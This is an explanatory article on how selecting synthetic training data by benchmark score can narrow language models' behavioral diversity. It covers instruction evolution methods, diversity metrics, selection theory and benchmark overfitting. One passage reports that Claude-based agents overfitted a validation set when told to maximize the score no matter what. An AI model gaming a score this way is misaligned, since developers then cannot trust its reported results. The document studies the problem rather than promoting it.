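# Selecting synthetic training data by benchmark score, and the loss of behavioral diversity in language models

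## How training instructions are evolved, selected and measured for diversity

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes and developers use to train another model, or the same one again. Developers usually generate a large amount, throw part of it away, train a model on the rest and look at its score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an agreed way of grading. They tend to keep changes to the data that raise the score and undo those that lower it.

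A benchmark score measures only what the test covers. Selecting data that suits the test could crowd out rare topics, unusual ways of solving a problem, or whole skills that the test doesn't cover. The trained model might then have less behavioral diversity, meaning a smaller range of behaviors. It might also cope worse with situations unlike its training, and safe behavior learned in one setting might fail to carry over to another. The argument is that selection by benchmark score reduces behavioral diversity, which in turn harms robustness or safety. No known study tests this whole chain in one experiment, so the evidence comes from separate studies. Papers on how developers generate and select instructions bear on the first step, selection by benchmark score. Some of them also measure the variety of the data, which is different from the variety of the trained model's behavior.

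### From instruction to trained model

A model trained only to predict text is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer by training it further on instructions paired with good responses. The first collections of these pairs recast existing datasets, such as those for translation or summarization, as instructions. In *WizardLM*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out that all the examples from one such dataset share a few wordings and usually ask for a single task, and that models trained this way tend to fail with real users. OpenAI instead hired people to write open-ended instructions. This worked well, but it is expensive, and human writers get tired and produce few hard instructions, so the obvious next step was to try having machines write them.

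Developers now usually train language models in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given response to each prompt. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training project, uses all three. Developers mostly use evolved instructions in supervised fine-tuning.

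Developers improve synthetic training data in a loop. A language model generates or rewrites instructions, and usually writes the responses too. Filters remove the failures. The developer then fine-tunes a model on what is left, scores it on chosen tests, and uses the score to decide whether to keep the change to the data. This last step is benchmark-guided selection, and the score is the fitness, a term from evolutionary computing for the number a search is designed to increase. Many published methods run only part of this loop.

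### Evol-Instruct: rewriting by fixed rules

Instruction evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites training instructions to make them harder or more varied, began with Evol-Instruct, a method that first circulated in 2023. Xu and colleagues started from the 52,000 instructions used to train Alpaca, an early open model from Stanford. A language model had generated these from only 175 human-written instructions. In each of four rounds, ChatGPT received every instruction with one of six rewriting prompts, chosen at random with equal probability. Five of the prompts are meant to make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or attaching complicated input such as a table or code. The sixth, the "in-breadth" prompt, is meant to produce a new, rarer instruction in the same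 domain.

The worked example in the paper starts from "1+1=?". One rewrite asks for the value of x if x³ + 2x + 3 = 7. Another turns the sum into a question about receiving a banana when you already have an apple, and a third asks in what situation 1+1 does not equal 2. The example also branches into a new instruction about the speed of light. One descendant of that instruction asks for a completed table of light speeds in air, water and glass, and another asks how many times faster light is than sound in a vacuum. The last question is harder partly because it doesn't make sense, since sound does not travel in a vacuum.

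Xu and colleagues use four rules to reject bad rewrites. A rewrite fails if ChatGPT judges it equal to the original, if the response to it contains "sorry" and is under about 80 words, if the response consists only of punctuation and filler words, or if the new instruction copies phrases from the rewriting prompt. When a rewrite fails, the old instruction returns to the pool for the next round. The "sorry" rule is meant to drop instructions that the model struggles to answer, but ChatGPT also typically refused harmful requests with a short apology, so the rule probably removes refusals from the training data too.

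Four rounds produced 250,000 instructions. The team sampled 70,000 of them, to match the size of a rival model's training data, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 13B on the sample. The team did not use benchmark scores at any stage to choose which data to keep.

Only one prompt in six is meant to add breadth, so an instruction that goes through four rounds has a (5/6)⁴, or about 48%, chance of never being rewritten with it. Even the in-breadth prompt stays within the domain of the instruction it starts from. The range of topics therefore depends heavily on the original 175 seeds and on the instructions a language model generated from them. The preprint version, *WizardLM* (2023), presents a scatter plot as evidence of greater topic diversity. It shows the instructions in 20 clusters, more spread out than in the plots for two other datasets. The plot was made with t-SNE, a projection method that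 distorts large distances, so the visual spread is rather weak evidence.

### Auto Evol-Instruct: searching for the rewriting method

Writing good rewriting prompts takes expertise, and prompts that suit conversation may not suit code. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, hand that job to a language model too. They state the aim as an optimization problem. Let e be a rewriting method, X_e the dataset it produces, and Q(X_e) the performance of a model after tuning on that dataset. The best method is

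`e* = argmax Q(X_e)`

that is, the method whose data gives the highest performance after tuning. Read literally, this is benchmark-guided selection of the rewriting method. The algorithm does something else.

It begins with a general prompt that tells a model to list ways of making an instruction more complex, draw up a plan, carry it out and review the result. In each optimization step the rewriting model applies the current prompt to a batch of ten instructions. A second model, GPT-4, then reads the rewrites, lists what went wrong and edits the prompt accordingly. It does this five times over, with random sampling, and so yields five candidate prompts. Each candidate rewrites a development set of 50 instructions, the rewriting model answers the results, and a few text rules decide which rewrites failed. The candidate with the lowest failure rate becomes the next prompt:

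`failure rate = (number of failed rewrites) / (size of the development set)`

The rules check how the response begins and ends. A response that starts with "Understood" or "Thank you" and ends with a question mark indicates that the rewritten instruction no longer poses a task. One that starts with "Sure" and ends with a question mark indicates missing detail, and "please provide" indicates lost information. This loop doesn't fine-tune any model or use any benchmark score, presumably because computing Q for every candidate would take fifty fine-tuning runs at the default settings of ten steps and five candidates.

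A low failure rate is only a rough proxy for performance, because an arithmetic problem that came back unchanged would get an ordinary answer and the text rules would count it as a success. An example in the paper comes close to this. In the original problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question asks for the total. The initial prompt produces a wordy version in which she "managed to distribute" clips to "individuals categorized as friends". GPT-4 criticizes the padding and edits the prompt, and the next version is clearer and mentions "changing quantities each month". The answer is still 48 + 24 = 72, reached by the same two steps.

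The results also show that optimizing the stand-in does not always serve the stated aim. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, rises at first but drops quickly after 12 optimization steps, even though the loop still selects for few failures. They suggest that the drop occurs because superfluous instructions accumulate in the prompt.

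Up to that point the method works well on most tests. Mistral-7B, a small model, scores 56.9% on GSM8K with the original data, 63.2% with Evol-Instruct and 70.7% with Auto Evol-Instruct. The ranking of the two rewriting methods reverses on AlpacaEval, an automated test of how well a model follows instructions, where the same model scores 86.7% with Evol-Instruct and 84.4% with Auto Evol-Instruct.

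Zeng and colleagues also measured the diversity of the data. They rewrote 100 instructions with each method, had a model tag the intentions and topics in them, and averaged the number of unique tags per instruction. The table gives this average, with the tuned model's benchmark score in brackets.

| Domain and test | Original data | Evol-Instruct | Auto Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, GSM8K | 1.39 (56.9) | 1.69 (61.4) | 2.20 (64.4) |
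| Chat, MT-Bench | 2.16 (5.95) | 3.15 (6.31) | 3.19 (6.71) |
| Code, HumanEval | 1.95 (57.9) | 2.37 (61.0) | 3.05 (64.0) |

Rewriting that raised scores also raised this measure of data diversity, which counts against the claim that optimizing for scores always makes data less diverse. The evidence for anything stronger is weak, because there are only three datasets per domain and the measured complexity of the instructions rises along with their diversity. In the chat domain, the last step also adds 0.40 points to the score with almost no change in tags. The team did not measure how varied the tuned models' own answers were.

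### Where selection acts

"Selection" can mean choosing among single examples, rewriting methods, whole data recipes, or published methods, and the criterion is different for each.

*Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that most synthetic-data methods simply sample a large set of prompts and responses from existing models, then filter out the low-quality ones. Quality may mean a correct final answer, a high rating from a trained scoring model, or passing a hand-written rule. These filters typically assess each example on its own, so a correct solution passes even if many others already use the same method.

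Auto Evol-Instruct compares rewriting methods and applies the best one to the whole dataset, so any bias in that method can affect every example. The choice of rewriting model can have the same effect. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (Hui, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared models of about 8 billion and 70 billion parameters as rewriters by tuning several other models on their output. Models tuned on the smaller rewriters' output generally scored better. The larger rewriters put more probability on the most likely next word, which narrowed the range of their outputs. In the third round of rewriting, however, nearly 70% of the smaller rewriters' versions of the Alpaca instructions were rated "very hard", and the model tuned on them got worse at following instructions and at code.

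A data recipe is the full specification of a training set: its sources, how the synthetic parts were generated, the filters, and the proportions of the mixture. In a search over recipes, the fitness is usually the benchmark score itself. *Tulu 3* reports choosing the best mix for supervised fine-tuning through experiments, and AI agents have begun to run such searches on their own. One safeguard is to hold back some benchmarks, and the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) notes that the Tulu 3 evaluation separates development benchmarks from unseen ones. A held-back benchmark can reveal that a gain is specific to the benchmarks used for selection, but a model can do well on both sets and still give near-identical answers every time.

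Selection also happens slowly, and without anyone directing it, as researchers choose which published methods to copy. Benchmark scores act as the measure of fitness here, because new methods get attention by beating older ones in a table of scores. These tables share many of the same benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues, Hui and colleagues, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tag-Evol*, all evaluate on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A method that improved something the usual benchmarks don't measure would have a harder time spreading.

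The benefit of Evol-Instruct can disappear with a stronger base model. Wang and colleagues reran the method with one modern rewriting model and three base models. On Mistral-7B, it raised the average score from 33.9 with the original data to 40.0. On the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 59.0 with either dataset, although the Evol-Instruct set was three times as large. They suspect that the stronger model already had the knowledge in the seed examples, and that rewriting one example at a time introduces too few new combinations. They also argue that a fixed set of rewriting strategies limits diversity because the rewriting model has its own biases. They instead sampled topic tags from across the dataset and had the rewriting model work them into each instruction, which raised the Qwen average to 61.7.

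These forms of selection build on one another. A recipe search chooses among datasets that researchers have generated with rewriting prompts copied from a successful paper and then filtered. A finding about one kind of selection does not automatically hold for another.

### What "diversity" refers to

The word covers at least five things, and evidence about one often gets quoted as if it were about another.

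- Coverage of the data: how many topics, tasks and styles the training set contains, and how much its examples resemble each other.
- Variety of answers to one prompt: whether a hundred requests for a short story give a hundred stories or one story with the names changed.
- Variety of solution strategies: whether the model can reach a correct result by more than one route, for example solving an equation by factoring and by formula.
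- Spread of competence across skills: whether the model is good at many kinds of task or very good at a few.
- Variety across models: whether models from different developers behave differently from each other.

The first is a property of a dataset, and the other four are forms of behavioral diversity. They can vary independently. For example, a model that words every proof differently but always argues by induction gives varied answers using a narrow set of strategies. Ten developers could also each release a model that gives varied answers, even though the ten models are much alike, so researchers also compare released models with one another.

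Spread of competence is the kind of diversity that an average hides most easily. The preprint *WizardLM* reports that, in an automatic evaluation, its model averages 78% of ChatGPT's level over 29 skills. The model scores above or close to 90% on 17 of them, but lags clearly in code, math and reasoning. Skill coverage, the number of skills or tags that appear in a dataset or that a model handles above some threshold, shows this unevenness, but it can't reveal the loss of a skill that was never on the list.

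### Measuring variety in text

The simplest measure is n-gram diversity, the number of distinct runs of n words divided by the total number of such runs. The answers "the cat sat" and "the cat slept" contain four word pairs, but "the cat" appears twice, so three are distinct and the score is 0.75. The measure takes little compute and needs no model. But swapping "cat" for "feline" in one answer raises the score without adding a new idea, and longer texts contain more repetition, so comparisons need texts of similar length.

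Mean embedding distance measures how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts close together, and the measure is the average distance over all pairs. Friedman and Dieng (2022) show in *The Vendi Score* that this average becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. Suppose a large collection falls into m equally big groups, with texts in the same group identical (distance 0) and texts in different groups entirely unlike (distance 1). Two random texts come from different groups with probability 1 − 1/m, so the average distance is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.98 for fifty. Halving the variety from fifty groups to twenty-five lowers the score only from 0.98 to 0.96.

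The Vendi Score avoids this by giving an effective number of distinct items. For n texts, write the similarity of every pair into an n × n table K, with 1 on the diagonal. Divide K by n and find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they work like shares of a population. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

`Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)`

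The score is n for n completely different texts and 1 for n identical texts. In the example with groups, it is m.

For example, if two answers have similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. When s = 0.5, these are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is about 0.562, and the score is about 1.75, which means the pair counts as about 1.75 distinct answers. When s = 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.199, and the score falls to about 1.22.

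A Vendi Score depends on the similarity function, which Friedman and Dieng deliberately leave to the user. Two essays may be nearly identical in topic but quite different in style, so the function determines whether they count as similar. Vendi Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same embedding model.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures against data of known diversity. They split diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each component, they built series of datasets in which only that component changed, then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did reasonably well on simulated points,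 but its average rank correlation fell by about half on real sentences from Wikipedia, and they advise against using it. The best single measure was Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and had an average correlation of 0.88 on real text. The Vendi Score came next among their recommendations, at 0.77. No measure responded to just one component, so a lower score on any of them could mean that topics disappeared, that a few topics took over, or that the topics moved closer together.

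### What pass@k measures

Work on math and code mostly uses another number. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability p, then

`pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k`

and the benchmark score is the average of this over all problems. To estimate it, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n samples per problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible k-sized batches that contain no correct answer. With four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 1/4 straight into the first formula gives about 0.44, and Chen's team show that this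 shortcut is biased.

If one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model's pass@16 is 1 − 0.5¹⁶, which is above 0.9999, while the second model's is still 0.5. A developer who selects on pass@1 alone has no reason to prefer either model.

This is why researchers treat a fall in pass@k at large k as a sign of narrowing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) subtracts the base model's pass@256 from the trained model's. A negative result means the trained model solves fewer problems within 256 attempts than the base model does, regardless of how its pass@1 changed.

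But the formula contains only p, so a model that solves each problem half the time by one memorized route has the same pass@k, for every k, as a model that succeeds equally often by ten different routes. Pass@k reflects how success is spread over problems, so it is a fair indicator of breadth of competence but a poor one of variety in strategies.

*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens in practice. The team trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math in two ways, using either a standard form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards or supervised fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct answers. Reinforcement learning gave a higher pass@1 (0.634 against 0.571), but the two methods were level at 32 attempts (0.969 and 0.972). Yet the correct solutions from reinforcement learning were about 15% less diverse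 in their three-word sequences, and the gap barely changed when the team cut all solutions to the same length. The number of different final answers per problem also fell under reinforcement learning and rose under fine-tuning, but most of that difference came from accuracy, since a model that is right more often gives fewer different wrong answers.

The study used only 100 test problems, so it could have missed a true difference of two or three percentage points at 32 attempts. It also compared both trained models with the starting model, which such studies often don't do. On harder competition problems, the reinforcement-learning model beat the fine-tuned one at pass@1, but neither did significantly better than the starting model. Without that baseline, the reinforcement-learning model's smaller loss would have looked like a gain.

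Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. For one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a difference between two papers' results may come from their temperature settings rather than from training. When k is very large, luck affects the score more, because flawed reasoning has more chances to reach the right final answer by accident. For that reason, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32.

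Some researchers now report a second number alongside pass@k. *SPS* (2026) calls pass@k "only an indirect proxy" for exploration and adds a direct measure of how similar a model's solutions are to each other. Rath and colleagues describe a newer metric, UCC@k, which groups correct answers by meaning and gives a higher score to a model whose correct answers fall into many groups. Most of the literature predates such measures, and a paper that reports only pass@k doesn't show how varied the model's solutions are.

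## Theory: what selection on a single score does to variety

The math of selecting by a single score is fairly simple and older than language models. It covers only the first step of the argument, how selection affects the variety of what remains.

### The top-scoring type takes over

Suppose a pool of training instructions contains several types, such as algebra problems, coding tasks and requests for advice. Write p_i(t) for the share of type i in round t, and s_i for its score. In each round the developer multiplies every share by exp(b s_i), where b is the strength of selection, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

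`p_i(t+1) = p_i(t) exp(b s_i) / Σ_j p_j(t) exp(b s_j)`

If b is 0, nothing changes. If b is very large, almost everything except the top type disappears in one round. Repeating the step t times gives

`p_i(t) ∝ p_i(0) exp(b t s_i)`

so the ratio of type i to type j grows by a factor of exp(b(s_i − s_j)) every round. Even a small gap in score compounds like interest, and in the long run the top-scoring type fills the whole pool. The strength b and the number of rounds t enter only as a product, so ten gentle rounds narrow the pool exactly as much as one round at ten times the strength.

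The table follows three types with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and b = 1. The effective number of types is the pool's Vendi Score. Items of the same type count as identical and items of different types as completely dissimilar, so the score is the exponential of the entropy of the types' shares.

| Round | Shares of the three types | Average score | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.84 | 2.80 |
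| 1 | 0.577, 0.283, 0.140 | 0.87 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 0.798, 0.176, 0.026 | 0.95 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.923, 0.075, 0.002 | 0.98 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 0.989, 0.011, 0.00002 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

A developer who watches only the average score sees it keep rising and can't tell that the effective number of types has more than halved by round 10. The gains also shrink as the pool loses variety, because the gain in each round is roughly b times the variance of the scores in the pool, which falls from 0.036 at the start to 0.003 after ten rounds.

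Selection can increase variety before reducing it. If the better of two types starts with 10% of the pool and leads by 0.2 points, the effective number of types rises from 1.38 to 2 over the first eleven rounds, as the shares even out, and then falls towards 1. A short-term rise in diversity, like the rise in tags that Zeng and colleagues measured, therefore does not rule out a later fall.

Computer scientists call this rule multiplicative weights, and it closely resembles the equations biologists use for natural selection. Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, analyze a version in which a gene variant's fitness depends on which variants of a second gene accompany it, so no variant has a fixed score. Such a system can have very many balanced states where several variants coexist, but Mehta and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions,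 almost every starting point leads to a single surviving variant of each gene. Diversity lasts only if something other than selection, such as mutation, maintains it.

### Retraining a model on its selected outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a similar result for generative models. In their setup a model produces K candidate outputs and a curator picks one. The chance of picking output x is exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all K candidates, where r(x) is the reward, meaning the curator's score. The next model trains only on the picks, then produces candidates of its own. For large K, one round changes the probability of each output to

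`p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]`

where E[exp(r)] is the average of exp(r) over the current model's outputs. This is the reweighting rule again, with b = 1 and single outputs in place of instruction types. With few candidates the narrowing is slower, because no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of K in one round.

The assumptions are strong. Each new model must reproduce the distribution of the picks exactly, with no limit on its capacity or on the amount of data. The reward must stay fixed and have a maximum, r*, and the starting model must already produce outputs that reach r* with positive probability. Then the model converges to

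`p*(x) = p_0(x) / P_0(r = r*) where r(x) = r*, and 0 elsewhere`

The limit is the starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. Outputs with lower rewards disappear, while those tied for the highest keep their original proportions relative to one another. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds a limit of the same form when curators' judgments are noisy.

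Ties make a large difference in practice. A fine-grained rating may have just one top output. But if the score only records whether a program passes its tests, the top set contains every passing program the starting model could write, including unusual ones. In this idealized setting, a pass/fail score removes no variety among correct answers. Real training uses finite samples, so some tied outputs are lost by chance. If each round draws N examples at random, with replacement, from the previous round's examples, the probability that two examples descend from different originals is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each round. The loss per round is negligible when N is large, but a rare output can be left out of one round's sample and disappear, which is also how model collapse begins.

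Ferbach and colleagues illustrate the theorem on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their image model generated 50,000 pictures and a simulated curator kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an airplane, the model produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely, which was not meant to favor any class. The class proportions still grew increasingly unequal, apparently because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

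Mixing in real data changes the outcome. Let each training set contain real data and curated outputs in the ratio 1 to λ. The new model is then

`p_{t+1}(x) = p_real(x)/(1 + λ) + λ p_curated(x)/(1 + λ)`

The first term guarantees every kind of output a minimum share of the training set. With λ = 1/2, two-thirds of the training set is real, so no kind of output can fall below two-thirds of its share in the real data, however badly it scores. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of exp(r) stays above its level in the real data, so selection still has an effect. They further prove that if the curated fraction is below 1/K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real data, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). In the CIFAR-10 experiment with λ = 1/2, the ten classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward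 rose and then leveled off. A purely synthetic instruction set has no such guaranteed minimum unless the developer keeps some of the original data in every round.

### What keeps several types alive

Real data is one source of fresh variation, and a small amount can keep types from disappearing. If the developer in the three-type example replaces a tenth of the pool each round with instructions in the original proportions, the shares settle near 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05, or about 1.76 effective types. But the fresh material has to contain the types that selection removes. Evol-Instruct's in-breadth prompt, for example, can't bring back a domain that has disappeared.

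Diminishing returns also preserve variety. The thousandth algebra problem probably teaches a model less than the first, so a type's score should fall as its share grows. If the scores in the example become 1.0 − p₁, 0.8 − p₂ and 0.5 − p₃, selection stops favoring any type once all three are equal, which happens at shares of about 0.57, 0.37 and 0.07. The mix then stays at 2.39 effective types, even if no fresh material is added.

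Whether similar examples bring diminishing returns depends on what the developer scores. A filter that rates each example on its own doesn't mark down redundant examples, so the plain reweighting rule applies. If the developer instead trains a model on the whole dataset and scores the model, redundant examples stop raising the score. Choosing whole data recipes by benchmark score should therefore narrow the data less than filtering example by example, at least within the skills the benchmark tests.

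A score can also reward coverage directly. An average over many separate skills does this in part, because a model that has mastered one skill can raise its score only by improving at the others. Adding a diversity measure such as the Vendi Score to the score goes further, but it protects only the kinds of difference that its similarity function detects.

The remaining safeguard is to select on several scores. Averaging them isn't enough, because the average is again a single score. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) have the curator randomly choose which of two rewards to apply for each pick. They prove that the model then keeps outputs near the top of both rewards, provided that the two top regions don't overlap, the starting model already produces outputs in both, and outputs in one region score poorly enough on the other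 reward. When the regions are far apart, each region's share of outputs approaches the fraction of picks that use its reward. Outputs near the top of neither reward still vanish.

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the entropy of the class proportions was 0.032 with one reward (about 1.0 effective classes out of ten), 1.098 with two equally frequent rewards (3.0) and 1.687 with five (5.4). But using several rewards protected variety less reliably than the idealized theory suggests. When the curator used one of two rewards only 30% of the time, the model collapsed almost totally, with an entropy of 0.036. If a 30% share had survived, entropy would have been at least 0.61. The effect also depends on how much the rewards conflict. In a simpler simulation with two clusters of points, the model collapsed towards a compromise when the two optima were close together. A set of benchmarks that all favor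 the same kind of training example would probably act much like one benchmark.

In all of these models, each type has a score that stays fixed or changes smoothly with its share. The models leave out deception, in which the score steers a search away from the steps needed to reach its goal.

### Behavior that the score does not measure

Two models can have the same benchmark score and behave differently on inputs the benchmark doesn't cover. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data. They trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage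 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

They found the same thing with BERT, an early language model. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main test. Their scores varied much more on stress tests, which probe for shortcuts such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share many words. A model's rank on the main test usually predicted little about its rank on a stress test, and for the word-overlap shortcut the correlation was 0.07. Selecting the model with the highest main-test score would therefore have had almost no bearing on how much it relied on that shortcut.

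Unmeasured traits can change in two ways when a developer selects on a score. A trait unrelated to the score drifts, because each round keeps some examples or models and drops others for reasons that have nothing to do with it. A trait that tends to occur together with high scores gets carried along. For small b, the reweighting rule gives the size of this second effect:

`change in the average trait ≈ b × covariance(score, trait)`

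If the trait is admitting uncertainty, and 20%, 60% and 40% of responses do so in the three types from the earlier example, the pool's average falls from 36% to 23% over ten rounds. If the rates of the first two types are swapped, the average rises from 44% to 57%. The scores, the selection and the loss of variety are the same in both cases.

The theory gives no reason to expect harm in any particular direction. A developer has to measure the sign of the covariance in the data, although the mechanism sometimes makes it easy to guess, as with Evol-Instruct's "sorry" rule and refusals. Sometimes the side effect is welcome. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 100 models, those with higher main scores also tended to handle spelling errors better (correlation about 0.4). A weaker, more general reason for caution is that if developers have already tuned a trait close to what they want, an accidental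 change can worsen it more than improve it. It therefore makes sense to test such traits again after each round of selection.

### Selection on noise

Every benchmark score is partly luck. If a model's true success rate on a type of problem is 60%, its score on a test of 164 such problems (the size of HumanEval) has a standard error of about 3.8 points. If a developer tries ten equally good data recipes and their luck is independent, the top score will overstate that recipe's quality by an average of 1.54 standard errors, or 5.9 points. With a hundred recipes, the average overestimate is 2.5 standard errors. With ten recipes and ten times as many problems, it falls to 1.9 points. In practice the overestimate is usually smaller, because similar models tend to fail on the same problems and so share much of their luck.

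If the recipes differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. About half of the lead is real when true quality and luck vary by the same amount. If the recipes are equally good, the developer gains nothing by choosing the winner and still discards the other nine, along with whatever variety they contained.

Language model developers have been able to benefit from this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company could test many private variants there and publish only the best one. In its simulations, the expected score rises with the number of variants tested.

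### Repeated use of the same test

A developer who uses one test for months also risks overfitting to it, because each result influences what they try next. The eventual winner may fit the test's particular questions and do worse on new questions of the same kind. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how bad this can get in a competition with hidden yes-or-no labels. A contestant submits k lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. The vote's score on the test beats chance by an amount that grows with √(k/n), where n is the number of test questions, although the contestant has learned nothing about the task. If the contestant instead fixes all k submissions in advance, the largest gap between a submission's score and its true accuracy grows only with √(log k / n). With a thousand submissions and 4,000 questions,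 ignoring constants, the first quantity is 0.5 and the second is 0.04.

Their remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. The possible error grows only with a power of log k, so even a very large number of submissions adds little error. Blum and Hardt suggest that this could explain why overfitting is often mild, since a researcher who only checks whether the latest model clearly beats the best so far behaves much like the Ladder.

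The best-known check, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019), found little overfitting. After the field had competed on the ImageNet test set for almost a decade, Recht and colleagues built a new one by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. Overfitting should have produced the opposite pattern, with the most recent and most heavily tuned models losing the most. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, since they could recover almost the original accuracies by choosing the easiest candidate images.

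That result eases the concern about luck but doesn't address narrowing. Even if a test had unlimited fresh questions, which would eliminate overfitting, selection on it would still favor only the skills it covers. The drop also shows how much accuracy can depend on small changes in the test data, even without overfitting.

More recent studies mostly agree with Recht and colleagues. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing training settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated scores consistently but slightly, and rankings barely changed. In 20 of the 24 main comparisons, the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The other four all came from a small paraphrase-detection task, so small language tests may be more vulnerable. Each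 search tried only 30 settings, far fewer than a long automated search would.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents repeatedly change a training program and check the result on a validation set, a dataset reserved for such comparisons. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the best so far found models as good as those found with full scores. On five classification tasks, the validation score differed from the score on unseen data by at most 1.9 points. Bertran and colleagues propose that the gap was small because good strategies can be described briefly. A fresh agent given a 32-token description, roughly two dozen words, came within 5% of the original result or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short can't carry much information about individual test questions. When the agents could read the validation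 examples and were told to maximize the score no matter what, they overfitted, with gaps above 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

By the same reasoning, the risk in selecting training data should depend on how finely the developer selects. A list of 70,000 instructions, each kept or dropped according to its effect on the benchmark, takes far longer to describe than the proportions of a mixture, and it leaves much more room to fit the test's quirks. Language models can also get inflated scores by learning benchmark questions during training, which was mostly not a problem for image classifiers. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points to evidence that this has happened, and a model that has memorized such questions could reproduce close variants of them when it writes synthetic data.

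Using several scores helps preserve variety, but it can also make a test unreliable sooner. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the Ladder's protection weakens when a benchmark has many criteria and users can weight them freely, because many more submissions can then count as the best under some weighting. The necessary test size grows with log k for a fixed number of criteria, but with √k once the number of criteria is itself of order log k. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with systems that send each question to one of two existing models at random, then combined the choices that the feedback favored. The final system ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials when the feedback covered separate tasks, compared with 49% when it covered only the overall score. These attacks were deliberate,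 and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development.

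## Experiments in evolutionary search: deception and quality-diversity algorithms

In evolutionary computation, a program makes random changes to candidate solutions, scores the results, and builds the next round from the ones it keeps. Each trial usually takes little computing time, so researchers can run the loop hundreds of thousands of times, restart it, and compare different rules for what to keep. Their experiments test how selection by score affects the variety of behavior, and sometimes how that variety affects robustness. The subjects are robots and small neural networks, so any lesson for language models is an analogy.

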